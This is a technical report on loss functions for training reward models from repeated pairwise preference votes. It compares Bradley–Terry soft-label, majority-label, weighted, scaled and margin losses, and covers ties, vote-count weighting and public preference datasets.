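# Loss functions for training reward models from repeated pairwise judgements

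## Repeated comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to score the responses people prefer above those they reject, then use its scores where asking people would take too long. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for fitting language models to human preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. The last step needs far more ratings than people could supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration on video games and simulated robots, Christiano,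 Leike and colleagues (2017) considered direct human feedback prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses, A and B, to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. This report calls each judgement a vote, whether it comes from a person (an annotator) or a language model (an LLM judge). Many datasets have one vote per pair, but others have several, and these often conflict. Training minimises a loss function, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the votes, so anyone who trains on such data has to decide how conflicting votes enter the loss.

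### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The standard loss comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each item i has a positive strength π_i, and i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports as the main fields of application. In a sports league the same two teams meet repeatedly, and the Bradley–Terry (BT) model allowed for such repeated comparisons from the start, before it became usual to collect one label per pair. The data are counts of how often each item beat each other item, and each win contributes one factor to the likelihood.

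To get from strengths to rewards, let the score be the logarithm of the strength, r = log π, and write Δ for the reward gap, the score of A minus the score of B. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_A gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero means even odds. In general the odds in favour of A are e^Δ, so a gap of log 4, about 1.39, corresponds to a response that wins four votes in five. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give an equivalent reading: the voter perceives each response's score plus some random noise, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever total is higher. The noise has the same spread for every response. In the BT model, then, votes that split evenly can only mean scores that lie close together.

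The loss follows by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's weights so that the observed votes come out as probable as possible. A vote for A has probability σ(Δ) and a vote for B has probability 1 − σ(Δ). If the votes are independent once the scores are fixed, their joint probability is a product; taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. A single vote for A therefore contributes

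−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The loss for a single vote for A is 0.69 at Δ = 0, 0.13 if the network scores A higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores B higher by 2. The slope is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so the push towards a larger gap is strongest when the network's scores contradict the vote. The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimises the loss for a single vote. In practice, other pairs limit the gap because they share the same weights, as does any regularisation (a penalty on extreme solutions).

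Votes determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves Δ and every predicted probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues describe the reward as identifiable up to an additive constant, and Christiano and colleagues, who called the position of the rewards underdetermined, shifted theirs to a mean of zero before using them. With language models, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant without changing the predicted probability for any pair. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax law is therefore no evidence that the poem is the better response. Votes do constrain the size of the differences, because doubling every score would turn a predicted 80% into 94%, and repeated votes can show whether that is wrong.

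### Counting the votes

If k of the n votes on a pair (A, B) favour A, the vote fraction is p̂ = k/n. The majority label is 1 if A got more votes and 0 if B did, so it doesn't record the margin or the number of votes.

| Votes (A–B) | n | k | p̂ | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5–4 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The majority label is the same for all three pairs. The vote fraction distinguishes them, but it ranks the 1–0 pair highest, although that pair has the least evidence. A single vote always gives a fraction of 0 or 1, even if the voter chose at random. Five votes are not much evidence either, since a fair coin produces a split of 4–1 or wider, in either direction, three times in eight.

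Under the BT model a pair with k votes out of n contributes the sum of its separate losses,

−k log σ(Δ) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

which for the 4–1 pair is −4 log σ(Δ) − log(1 − σ(Δ)). Reward modelling mostly uses a close relative of this expression, the cross-entropy between a target q and the prediction σ(Δ):

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The target q can be any number from 0 to 1. When q = 1, the expression equals the loss on a single vote for A.

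Christiano and colleagues wrote their reward loss in this form. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which they preferred. The researchers stored the answer as a distribution μ over the two clips, with all the mass on the chosen clip, or half on each if the contractor rated them equally good. They left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. The formula would also accept a vote fraction, but here μ recorded a single answer from one person, so it took a value between 0 and 1 only for ties. They accounted for unreliable answers separately by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however large the reward gap becomes.

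A year later, in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) trained a reward model for machine translation. They used the loss of Christiano and colleagues, with the target set to the relative frequency with which raters preferred one translation to the other. For each pair, this loss is the summed loss above divided by n. They compared pairwise votes with five-point ratings, and human votes with simulated ones, but never vote fractions with majority labels, so their experiments don't settle whether the fraction was a good choice. The pairwise reward models did worse than the ones trained on ratings, and the researchers attributed this to overfitting on very little data.

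### Where repeated votes come from

A 4–1 record could come from five people, one person asked five times, or a language model sampled five times. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but you can infer different things from the dissenting vote.

When several annotators disagree about a pair, someone may have made a mistake, the two responses may be about equally good, or the annotators may want different things from a response. Asking the same annotator again removes the differences between people and leaves only that person's inconsistency. Kreutzer and colleagues measured how well raters agreed with one another and with themselves. Fourteen students judged 400 pairs of German-to-English translations, and 100 of the pairs were repeated later in the task. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.51 within raters and 0.24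 between them, so raters agreed with themselves more than with one another but were still well short of fully consistent.

A newer and smaller measurement supports this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how language models use memory, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. One way to read that figure is to suppose that a person picks their usual favourite with probability p on each occasion, independently of the last. The two sessions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and p = 0.8 gives exactly 0.68. This idealised model treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores "about the same" answers, and the sample is only ten people. But it suggests that a record like 4–1 could come from one person judging the same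 pair repeatedly, without any disagreement between people.

Developers can easily repeat a comparison with an LLM judge, either by sampling the judge again on the same input or by swapping the order of the two responses. Resampling shows how much the verdict varies from sample to sample. Swapping the order helps correct for position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second). If a judge always picks the first response, ten samples with A first give 10–0, and ten with B first give 0–10. More samples in a single order would not remove this bias, but combining the two orders gives an even split, which correctly reflects that the judge's verdicts carry no information about the responses. Real judges are less extreme, though not always by much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) cite 2023 work that found position biases of between 25% and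 75% for judges built on GPT-4 and Claude. Their own human data showed a difference of 5.1 percentage points, part of which may reflect stronger models having written more of the second responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) replicates position and format effects in LLM judges.

The last kind of repetition occurs when the same response appears in several different pairs. An annotator who ranks four responses to one prompt supplies six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. Each pair has only one vote, so n = 1 throughout. The BT model still connects the pairs, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. This also allows the model to rank two responses that were never compared directly.

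### Datasets that keep several votes per pair

MultiPref is probably the most useful public dataset for these questions. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains on it, it contains 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts, and each pair has votes from two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers, out of a pool of 227 annotators. Each vote comes with a strength (clear or slight), the time the annotator spent, and an annotator identifier. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the identifiers to estimate each annotator's reliability.

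Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs. That count excludes pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference, so the share with any split is at least that high. Agreement was 0.268 on quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ. On this scale, too, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and a disagreement counts more the further apart the two answers are. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues converted the score differences into preferences and found that 24% of pairs diverged, with a κ of 0.389.

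The NVIDIA researchers who built HelpSteer2 collected direct preferences alongside the ratings but released them only later. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes their larger collection of direct preferences, which involved over 6,400 annotators. Agreement looks far better in these two collections, but the figures were calculated after filtering.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Weighted κ |
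|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 (ratings) | about 12,000 | 3–5 | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 after filtering | 3–5 | 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 after filtering | 3–5 | 0.890 filtered |

The filtering excludes every pair whose retained votes disagree about which response is better. Annotators answered on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar votes, discarded the pair if those votes spanned more than two points, and rounded their mean to get an overall preference. They did not train on pairs that rounded to zero. If the three retained votes point in different directions, they must all be −1 or 1 to fit within two points, so their mean is ±1/3, which rounds to zero. The votes removed as outliers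 may well have been dissent: five votes of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2 are a 3–2 split, but they enter the training set as a unanimous preference with a rounded strength of 2. A κ near 0.9 therefore describes agreement after filtering, and a reward model can learn very little about contested pairs from these filtered training sets.

Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a near-zero average signals low confidence and may only add noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that dataset builders should release annotator-level preferences as a rule. It notes that HelpSteer2 was first released with only mean scores and that an update added the individual annotations.

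Most training still discards the counts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) observes that typical alignment datasets reduce several annotators' votes to one majority label, and that several high-profile deployments train only on such labels. Although the experiments in *ResponseRank* had four votes per pair, they used one drawn at random for training, to imitate ordinary data collection, and the majority label for testing. With the 4–1, 5–4 and 1–0 pairs, one could train on one randomly drawn vote per pair, all fifteen votes, three vote fractions, or three identical labels in favour of A.

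## Why a loss on vote fractions equals a loss on separate votes

A developer can use all five votes on the 4–1 pair by putting five records in the training set, four favouring A and one favouring B, or by using a single record with the vote fraction 0.8 as its target. At any reward gap, the total loss on the five records is exactly five times the loss on the single record, so both have the same minimiser. Complications arise when some pairs have more votes than others, or when the loss uses the vote fraction as something other than a cross-entropy target.

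### The identity

Every vote on a pair has the same Δ, so the proof can start from the summed BT loss of the previous section. With 1 − σ(Δ) written as σ(−Δ), it is

−k log σ(Δ) − (n − k) log σ(−Δ)

= n·[−p̂ log σ(Δ) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−Δ)]

= n·CE(p̂, σ(Δ)).

The first step factors out n and replaces k/n with p̂. The expression left in the brackets is the cross-entropy (CE) between the vote fraction and the predicted probability.

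The cross-entropy splits further into a part that training can reduce and a part that it can't:

CE(p̂, σ(Δ)) = KL(p̂‖σ(Δ)) + H(p̂).

Here H(p̂) = −p̂ log p̂ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂) is the entropy of the votes, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p̂ log(p̂/σ(Δ)) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/σ(−Δ)), which is zero when the prediction equals the vote fraction and positive otherwise. When H and KL are added, the terms containing log p̂ and log(1 − p̂) cancel, leaving the cross-entropy. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) derives the same decomposition for a label that may be a soft value aggregated from several raters.

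One can also derive a loss from k, the number of votes for A, instead of from the list of votes. If the votes are independent, k has a binomial distribution. Its negative log-likelihood is the summed loss above minus log C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of possible orders of k votes for A and n − k votes for B. The 4–1 pair has five such orders, so the two losses differ by log 5 ≈ 1.61 at every reward gap.

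The votes need to be independent only if the sum is read as a likelihood. The two losses are equal by algebra, and would be equal even if four of the five votes were copies of the first. Their equality is therefore not evidence that the five votes should be counted as five independent observations.

The identity also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, a scaled difference of log-probabilities replaces Δ, and it is also the same for every vote on a pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as an estimate of the true BT probability, such as the average of M binary votes. It describes an existing DPO loss with such labels as minimising the KL divergence between label and prediction. The paper assumes that the binary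 votes come from a BT model, but the identity holds without this assumption.

### The minimiser, worked for the 4–1 pair

A vote for A contributes a slope of −(1 − σ(Δ)) to the loss and a vote for B contributes σ(Δ). The total is

−k(1 − σ(Δ)) + (n − k)σ(Δ) = n(σ(Δ) − p̂).

Gradient descent therefore widens the gap while the prediction is below the vote fraction and narrows it once the prediction is above. The second derivative, nσ(Δ)σ(−Δ), is always positive, so there is at most one minimum. Call a pair free if training can set its gap without affecting any other pair. For a free pair the minimum lies where σ(Δ) = p̂, which means

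Δ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = log(k/(n − k)).

For the 4–1 pair this is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. A unanimous pair, like a single vote, has no finite minimiser.

| Δ | Loss on a vote for A | Loss on a vote for B | Mean over the five votes | KL part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| 1.386 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 | 0.027 |
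| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.649 | 0.148 |

At Δ = 1, the average loss over the separate votes is (4 × 0.313 + 1.313)/5 ≈ 0.513, and the loss on the vote fraction is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 ≈ 0.513. The lowest possible loss per vote at any Δ is 0.500, the entropy of a 4–1 split. A reward model whose loss levels off at 0.500 on such pairs has therefore fitted them perfectly.

In real training, few pairs have a score gap that can be set independently of the others. Suppose annotators compare three responses with five votes per pair, and A beats B 4–1, B beats C 4–1, but A beats C only 3–2. Matching the first two results requires gaps of 1.39 each, which would put A 2.77 above C, but matching the 3–2 result requires a gap of 0.41. No scores can match all three vote fractions. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each score gives the weaker condition that each response's predicted total of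 votes must equal the number it actually won. Here the solution puts A about 0.58 above B and C about 0.58 below B. The model then predicts 64% for each 4–1 result and 76% for the 3–2 result, so A's predicted total is 3.2 + 3.8 = 7 votes, as observed. Zermelo's iterative method for fitting strengths, which *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) reproduces, solves these same equations. It needs only the win counts for each pair, which can be recovered from the vote fractions if n, the number of votes per pair, is also recorded.

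### Averaging the labels first

The identity is a special case of something more general, which is easiest to see after rewriting the cross-entropy. Because log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, a target q gives

CE(q, σ(Δ)) = log(1 + e^Δ) − qΔ.

The target q appears only once in the loss, multiplied by Δ, so at a fixed gap the loss is an affine (straight-line) function of q. The average of several points on a straight line lies on the line at the average of their positions. Averaging the losses for several targets therefore gives the loss for the average target, even when the targets are not 0 or 1.

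The equality also holds for judgements with a stated confidence. Suppose three judges put the probability that A is better at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At Δ = 1 their losses are 0.413, 0.713 and 1.013, with a mean of 0.713. Averaging the probabilities first gives a target of 0.6, for which the loss is also 0.713. The average must be over probabilities, because averaging the three log-odds and converting back gives a target of 0.64, which has a different minimiser.

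Because of the same property, uncertainty within each judge and disagreement between judges can produce the same loss. For example, five judges who are each 60% sure of A produce the same loss as three who are certain of A and two who are certain of B. If a later decision depends on that difference, the developer has to store it separately from the target.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists several ways to get a soft label from an LLM judge: averaging the outcomes of repeated binary queries, asking the judge for a numerical preference score, and using the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that stand for each verdict. By the identity, training on the average of repeated queries is the same as training on each verdict. As the number of queries grows, that average approaches the token probabilities, provided that the verdict is a single token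 and the developer would have sampled from those same probabilities. A single query for the token probabilities can then replace many sampled verdicts. A stated score may not match the average, since a judge that reports 70% need not choose A in 70% of samples.

Being affine doesn't by itself make a loss recover the vote fraction. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove that both the cross-entropy and a generalised hinge loss are affine in the label. The hinge loss charges nothing once the preferred response leads by a margin C, and for a soft label q it is

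q·max(C − Δ, 0) + (1 − q)·max(C + Δ, 0).

Separate votes and vote fractions are again interchangeable with the hinge loss. Its slope between −C and C is 1 − 2q, which is negative for every majority in favour of A, and beyond C the slope is positive unless the votes are unanimous. The minimiser is therefore Δ = C for both a 4–1 pair and a 5–4 pair. Even if every vote is kept, the gap reflects only which side has the majority. In the BT loss, the logarithms make the size of the gap depend on the split.

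### Labels that agree only on average

Liu and colleagues use the affine property to prove a related result about populations. They started from the way developers handle graded answers. The Llama team at Meta, for example, collected four levels of preference, then merged the top two for post-training and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues asked when such answers could serve as numerical labels between 0 and 1.

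The proof treats each annotator as a random draw from the whole population, some share of which prefers A. The only assumption is that, for every pair, the expected label equals this share. Any two labelling schemes that satisfy it have the same expected loss for every possible reward model, as long as the loss is affine in the label. This follows because the expectation can then be moved inside the loss, so both schemes give the loss evaluated at the same expected label.

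If 80% of the population prefers A in a pair, a binary scheme returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A scheme that allows ties could return 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which also averages 0.8. At Δ = 1 its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.313 + 0.4 × 0.813 ≈ 0.513, the same as in the table above.

This is the closest published result to the identity, but it concerns expected losses, whereas the identity holds exactly for whatever votes a pair received. Liu and colleagues also say that their method doesn't require several labels per pair. The two results are linked if the n votes on a pair are random draws from the population. The expected vote fraction and the expected value of one vote picked at random then both equal the population share, for any n. With unlimited pairs, a single vote per pair would therefore lead to the same reward model as complete vote fractions.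 With limited data the choice matters, and Liu and colleagues prove separately that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model overfits.

Majority labels don't satisfy the assumption. If 80% of the population prefers A, the majority of five random votes favours A 94% of the time, so the expected label is 0.94.

The theorem applies only if the answers are right on average, and graded answers may also fail this condition. Coding "slightly better" as 0.75 is right on average only if annotators use the phrase to mean that 75% of the population prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues suggest defining it this way in the annotation guidelines. Annotators would then have to estimate everyone else's preferences instead of reporting their own, which is harder, so their answers may still not be right on average.

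### Pairs with different numbers of votes

Over a dataset, the loss on separate votes is the sum of n·CE(p̂, σ(Δ)) across pairs. If every pair has the same number of votes n, as in MultiPref, then n is a common factor and dropping it doesn't change where the minimum is. If n varies between pairs, dropping it gives a different objective.

Suppose the same two responses appear twice in a dataset, once with a single vote from a pilot round (1–0) and once with nine votes from the main collection (5–4). Both records have the same reward gap. Six of the ten votes favour A, so the loss on separate votes is smallest at a gap of ln(6/4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, a predicted probability of 60%. An unweighted loss on vote fractions counts the pilot vote as much as the other nine together. The average fraction is then (1 + 5/9)/2 = 7/9, and the loss is smallest at a gap of ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25, a predicted probability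 of 78%. Multiplying each record's loss by its number of votes, n, moves the minimum back to ln 1.5.

The weights would make no difference if the model could fit both pairs independently, since each prediction would then reach its own minimiser. A neural network is somewhere in between, because it can fit different pairs differently but similar pairs affect the same parameters. How much the two objectives differ in practice therefore depends on how much n varies and on whether the pairs with few votes differ systematically from the rest.

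Published formulas often leave out the vote counts. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged their loss over pairs, although they had shown raters some of the pairs twice. If they pooled both showings, those pairs had about twice as many votes as the others, and each vote on them counted about half as much. Lai and colleagues also leave vote counts out of their average over labelled pairs. This may be deliberate, since a developer may want every pair to matter equally, for instance if some pairs received extra votes only because an annotation batch ran long. But only the loss that weights each pair by its vote count gives the maximum-likelihood fit to the votes.

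Even with equal n, training on separate votes differs from training on vote fractions in two practical ways. First, summing five votes makes the data term five times as large, so a fixed penalty on the network's weights has less influence than it would with a single vote fraction. Dividing the summed loss by the total number of votes removes this difference. Second, the two training runs won't produce identical weights, even though they minimise the same function. Developers usually update the weights after small random batches, and a single vote on the 4–1 pair gives a slope of either σ(Δ) − 1 or σ(Δ). These slopes average σ(Δ) − 0.8, which is the slope for the vote fraction, but they vary around that average with variance p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.16. The vote fraction has no such variation, and it needs one pass through the network instead of five.

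### Ties

The identity still holds when a tie counts as half a vote for each side. A tie is then a judgement with a target of 0.5, and k is the number of votes for A plus half the number of ties. Fang and colleagues convert the votes in four datasets this way, then store the response with more than half the votes as the chosen one, with its share as the soft label. Swapping A and B to put the chosen response first doesn't change the cross-entropy, because q becomes 1 − q and Δ becomes −Δ.

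Keeping ties pulls the gap towards zero. Suppose there are three votes for A, one for B and two ties. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, A's vote fraction is 4/6 and the gap that minimises the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Without the ties, the fraction is 3/4 and the minimising gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Some losses treat a neutral answer differently. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where contributors compare videos, derives its loss from the BT model, with ratings of r = 1 and r = −1 for the two possible preferences. In terms of the gap Δ, the loss is log(1 + e^(−rΔ)). The platform also accepts ratings in between, but at r = 0 the loss is log 2 whatever the gap, so a neutral rating has no influence. The paper gives this as a reason why the BT model no longer fits. It also means that averaging the losses is not equivalent to averaging the labels. A rating of 1 and a rating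 of −1 together pull the gap towards zero, but their average, 0, has no effect on it.

The identity shows how to combine votes, but not which votes belong in the data. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) used an LLM judge to compare pairs of recorded behaviours, presenting each pair in both orders. When the two answers contradicted each other, discarding the pair worked better than keeping it with a label of 0.5, which by the identity is the same as keeping both votes. Early in training, the judge struggled to tell the behaviours apart, and many of its labels were unfounded. A label of 0.5 pushes the two scores together, which is appropriate if the behaviours are equally good but misleading if the judge couldn't see the difference.

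### Losses that are not affine in the target

For a general loss L(q, Δ), let the Jensen gap be the difference between the average loss on the separate votes and the loss on their average:

G(Δ) = p̂·L(1, Δ) + (1 − p̂)·L(0, Δ) − L(p̂, Δ).

The name comes from Jensen's inequality, by which G is never negative if L is convex in q (curves upwards) and never positive if L is concave. G is zero for every vote fraction only if L is affine in q. A non-zero gap doesn't matter for training if G is the same at every Δ, because the two losses then differ by a constant and share a minimiser. If G varies with Δ, the minimiser generally moves, because the loss on the vote fraction has slope −G′(Δ) where the loss on separate votes is flat.

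Squared error is the benign case. With L(q, Δ) = (σ(Δ) − q)², expanding the squares gives

G(Δ) = p̂(1 − p̂),

which is just the variance of the votes. For the 4–1 pair at Δ = 1, the average squared error over separate votes is 0.165 and the squared error against the vote fraction is 0.005, a difference of 0.16. The difference is 0.16 at every other gap too, so both versions are smallest at σ(Δ) = 0.8. The constants for different pairs differ, but none depends on the network's weights, so the result also holds for a whole dataset as long as both versions weight the pairs equally. It carries over to a squared loss on the reward gap itself, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives with the target (2p̂ − 1)/(2β) for a constant β, because this target is the average of the targets for the separate votes.

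Replacing the vote fraction with the majority label moves the minimiser. For the 4–1 pair, the rewritten cross-entropy gives an average loss of log(1 + e^Δ) − 0.8Δ on the separate votes and a loss of log(1 + e^Δ) − Δ on the majority label. The difference, 0.2Δ, grows with the reward gap, and the minimiser moves from 1.386 to infinity.

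## Losses that use the vote fraction as a label, a weight or a margin

The soft-label loss uses the vote fraction as its cross-entropy target and has a finite minimiser for every pair with split votes. Many other losses keep the majority label and use the vote fraction to change how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. Some of these losses behave similarly while the scores are close but differently once the network ranks the pair correctly.

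Let A be the response with more votes, so p̂ > 1/2. Let ℓ(t) = −log σ(t) be the loss on a single vote. Let w = 2p̂ − 1 be the net vote, the share of votes left after each vote for B cancels one for A. The net vote is 0.6 for the 4–1 pair, 0.11 for the 5–4 pair and 1 for any unanimous pair. The developer chooses the constants c and m, and ε is the assumed rate at which votes flip at random.

| Loss | Formula | Slope | Minimiser for a free pair | Purpose |
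|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | p̂ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̂)ℓ(−Δ) | σ(Δ) − p̂ | ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) | Match the vote fraction |
| Majority label | ℓ(Δ) | −σ(−Δ) | Infinite | Learn which response won |
| Weighted majority | wℓ(Δ) | −wσ(−Δ) | Infinite | Give contested pairs less influence |
| Scaled gap | ℓ(wΔ) | −wσ(−wΔ) | Infinite | Shrink updates from contested pairs |
| Margin | ℓ(Δ − m) | −σ(m − Δ) | Infinite | Widen the gap on clear pairs |
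| Squared | (Δ − cw)² | 2(Δ − cw) | cw | Keep every gap finite |
| Noise-corrected, averaged over votes | log(1 + e^Δ) − qΔ, with q = (p̂ − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | σ(Δ) − q | ln(q/(1 − q)) if q < 1 | Undo random flips |

The slopes for the 4–1 pair show how the logistic losses separate. A negative slope means that training widens the gap.

| Δ | Soft label | Majority | Weighted | Scaled gap | Margin (m = 0.6) |
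|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.300 | −0.500 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.646 |
| 1 | −0.069 | −0.269 | −0.161 | −0.213 | −0.401 |
| 2 | +0.081 | −0.119 | −0.072 | −0.139 | −0.198 |
| 3 | +0.153 | −0.047 | −0.028 | −0.085 | −0.083 |

At Δ = 0, the soft-label, weighted and scaled losses all have slope −w/2, so a network that starts with nearly equal scores receives the same initial gradient from each. By Δ = 2, the soft-label loss is reducing the gap between the scores, while the other two are still increasing it.

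### Majority labels and net-vote weights

For any split, the soft-label loss equals

ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̂)Δ,

which is the majority-label loss plus a penalty on the gap, as in the earlier comparison for the 4–1 pair. The penalty's rate is the share of votes for B.

Weighting the majority-label loss by w brings back some of the information about the split. Pairing each vote for B with a vote for A splits the soft-label loss in another way:

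p̂ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̂)ℓ(−Δ) = wℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̂)[ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ)].

The first term on the right is the weighted loss, and the bracket contains the loss from the cancelled votes. The bracket has the same value at Δ and −Δ and is smallest at zero, so it pulls the scores together. In the 4–1 pair, the vote for B cancels one vote for A, leaving three net votes for A, and the weighted loss omits the two cancelled votes. If each pair's loss is also multiplied by its number of votes, n, records of 3–0 and 51–48 give the same weighted loss, 3ℓ(Δ), although 99 votes that split almost evenly are good evidence that the two responses are close.

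A weight can't change the optimal reward difference for a free pair, which stays at infinity. When pairs share parameters, the weight gives clear pairs more influence on the fit. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) computes the weight 2|p − 0.5| from a researcher's stated confidence and applies it only in evaluation, so an error on a pair with p = 0.5 isn't penalized. The training labels are still binary.

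### Scaling the gap inside the sigmoid

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, by Furuta and colleagues, moves the net vote inside the sigmoid. It starts from DPO, where Δ is a constant β times a difference of log-probabilities relative to a reference model. The paper replaces the preferred response's likelihood with a geometric average of both responses' likelihoods, using exponents p̂ and 1 − p̂, and replaces the rejected response's likelihood with the same average with the exponents swapped. The derivation treats the normalising constants as fixed and drops them. After taking logarithms, each response's log-probability has weight p̂ with one sign and 1 − p̂ with the other, so Δ becomes (2p̂ − 1)Δ. The resulting loss, ℓ(wΔ), has the same form as *Tournesol*'s loss for graded ratings.

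The scaled loss never exceeds the soft-label loss. The function ℓ is convex, and wΔ is the weighted average of Δ and −Δ with weights p̂ and 1 − p̂, so Jensen's inequality gives

ℓ(wΔ) ≤ p̂ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p̂)ℓ(−Δ).

The two losses are equal only at Δ = 0 or when the votes are unanimous. For the 4–1 pair at Δ = 2, the values are 0.263 and 0.527. The lower value comes from the formula and doesn't indicate a better fit, so a developer can't choose between these losses by comparing their training curves.

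Unlike weighting, scaling also pushes the 4–1 pair apart faster than a unanimous pair with the same gap once that gap exceeds about 1.6. The table of slopes shows this at Δ = 2, where the scaled loss pushes the 4–1 pair harder than the majority-label loss, which is what a unanimous pair receives under either scheme. With weak regularisation, the scaled loss can therefore give the contested pair the larger final gap. For example, if a small penalty of 0.005Δ² keeps the gaps finite, a unanimous pair settles at 3.36, while the 4–1 pair settles at 4.28 under the scaled loss, 2.96 under the weighted loss and 1.31 under the soft-label loss.

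A theorem in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this. The paper studies losses of the form Φ(s) − cs, where s is the reward gap, c is a graded comparison and Φ is a convex function. The soft-label loss belongs to this family, up to a constant, with s = Δ/2 and c equal to the net vote. For comparisons on a continuous scale, the paper proves that slightly strengthening a comparison in favour of A can't reduce A's lead at the nearby minimum. The proof requires that a stronger comparison always increase the push towards A. The scaled loss meets that condition only while wΔ is below about 1.28, because above that value a larger net vote weakens the push.

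When the votes split evenly, w is zero and the pair has no effect on training under the scaled loss. Furuta and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the soft-label loss forces the likelihoods of two equally good responses into balance, which they consider unnecessary. *Tournesol* counts it as a fault. That view is more convincing for a reward model, because two responses that people like equally should get similar scores, whereas a language model can do well without making them equally likely.

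### Margins and squared error

With a margin, the gap between the two rewards must be wider before the loss becomes small. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) gives the usual motivation, that a reward model should learn the distance between two responses as well as their order, and argues that ignoring distance can lead to overfitting on noisy data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that the developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four reported strengths of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". With repeated votes, the margin m could rise with the vote fraction w, for instance m = w.

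Setting m = w widens the score gap on clear pairs but hardly reduces the influence of contested ones. At Δ = 0, the loss on the 5–4 pair has a slope of −0.53, compared with −0.06 when w is used as a weight. The margin also means that σ(Δ) is no longer the model's estimate of how often people prefer A, because training fits σ(Δ − m) to the label.

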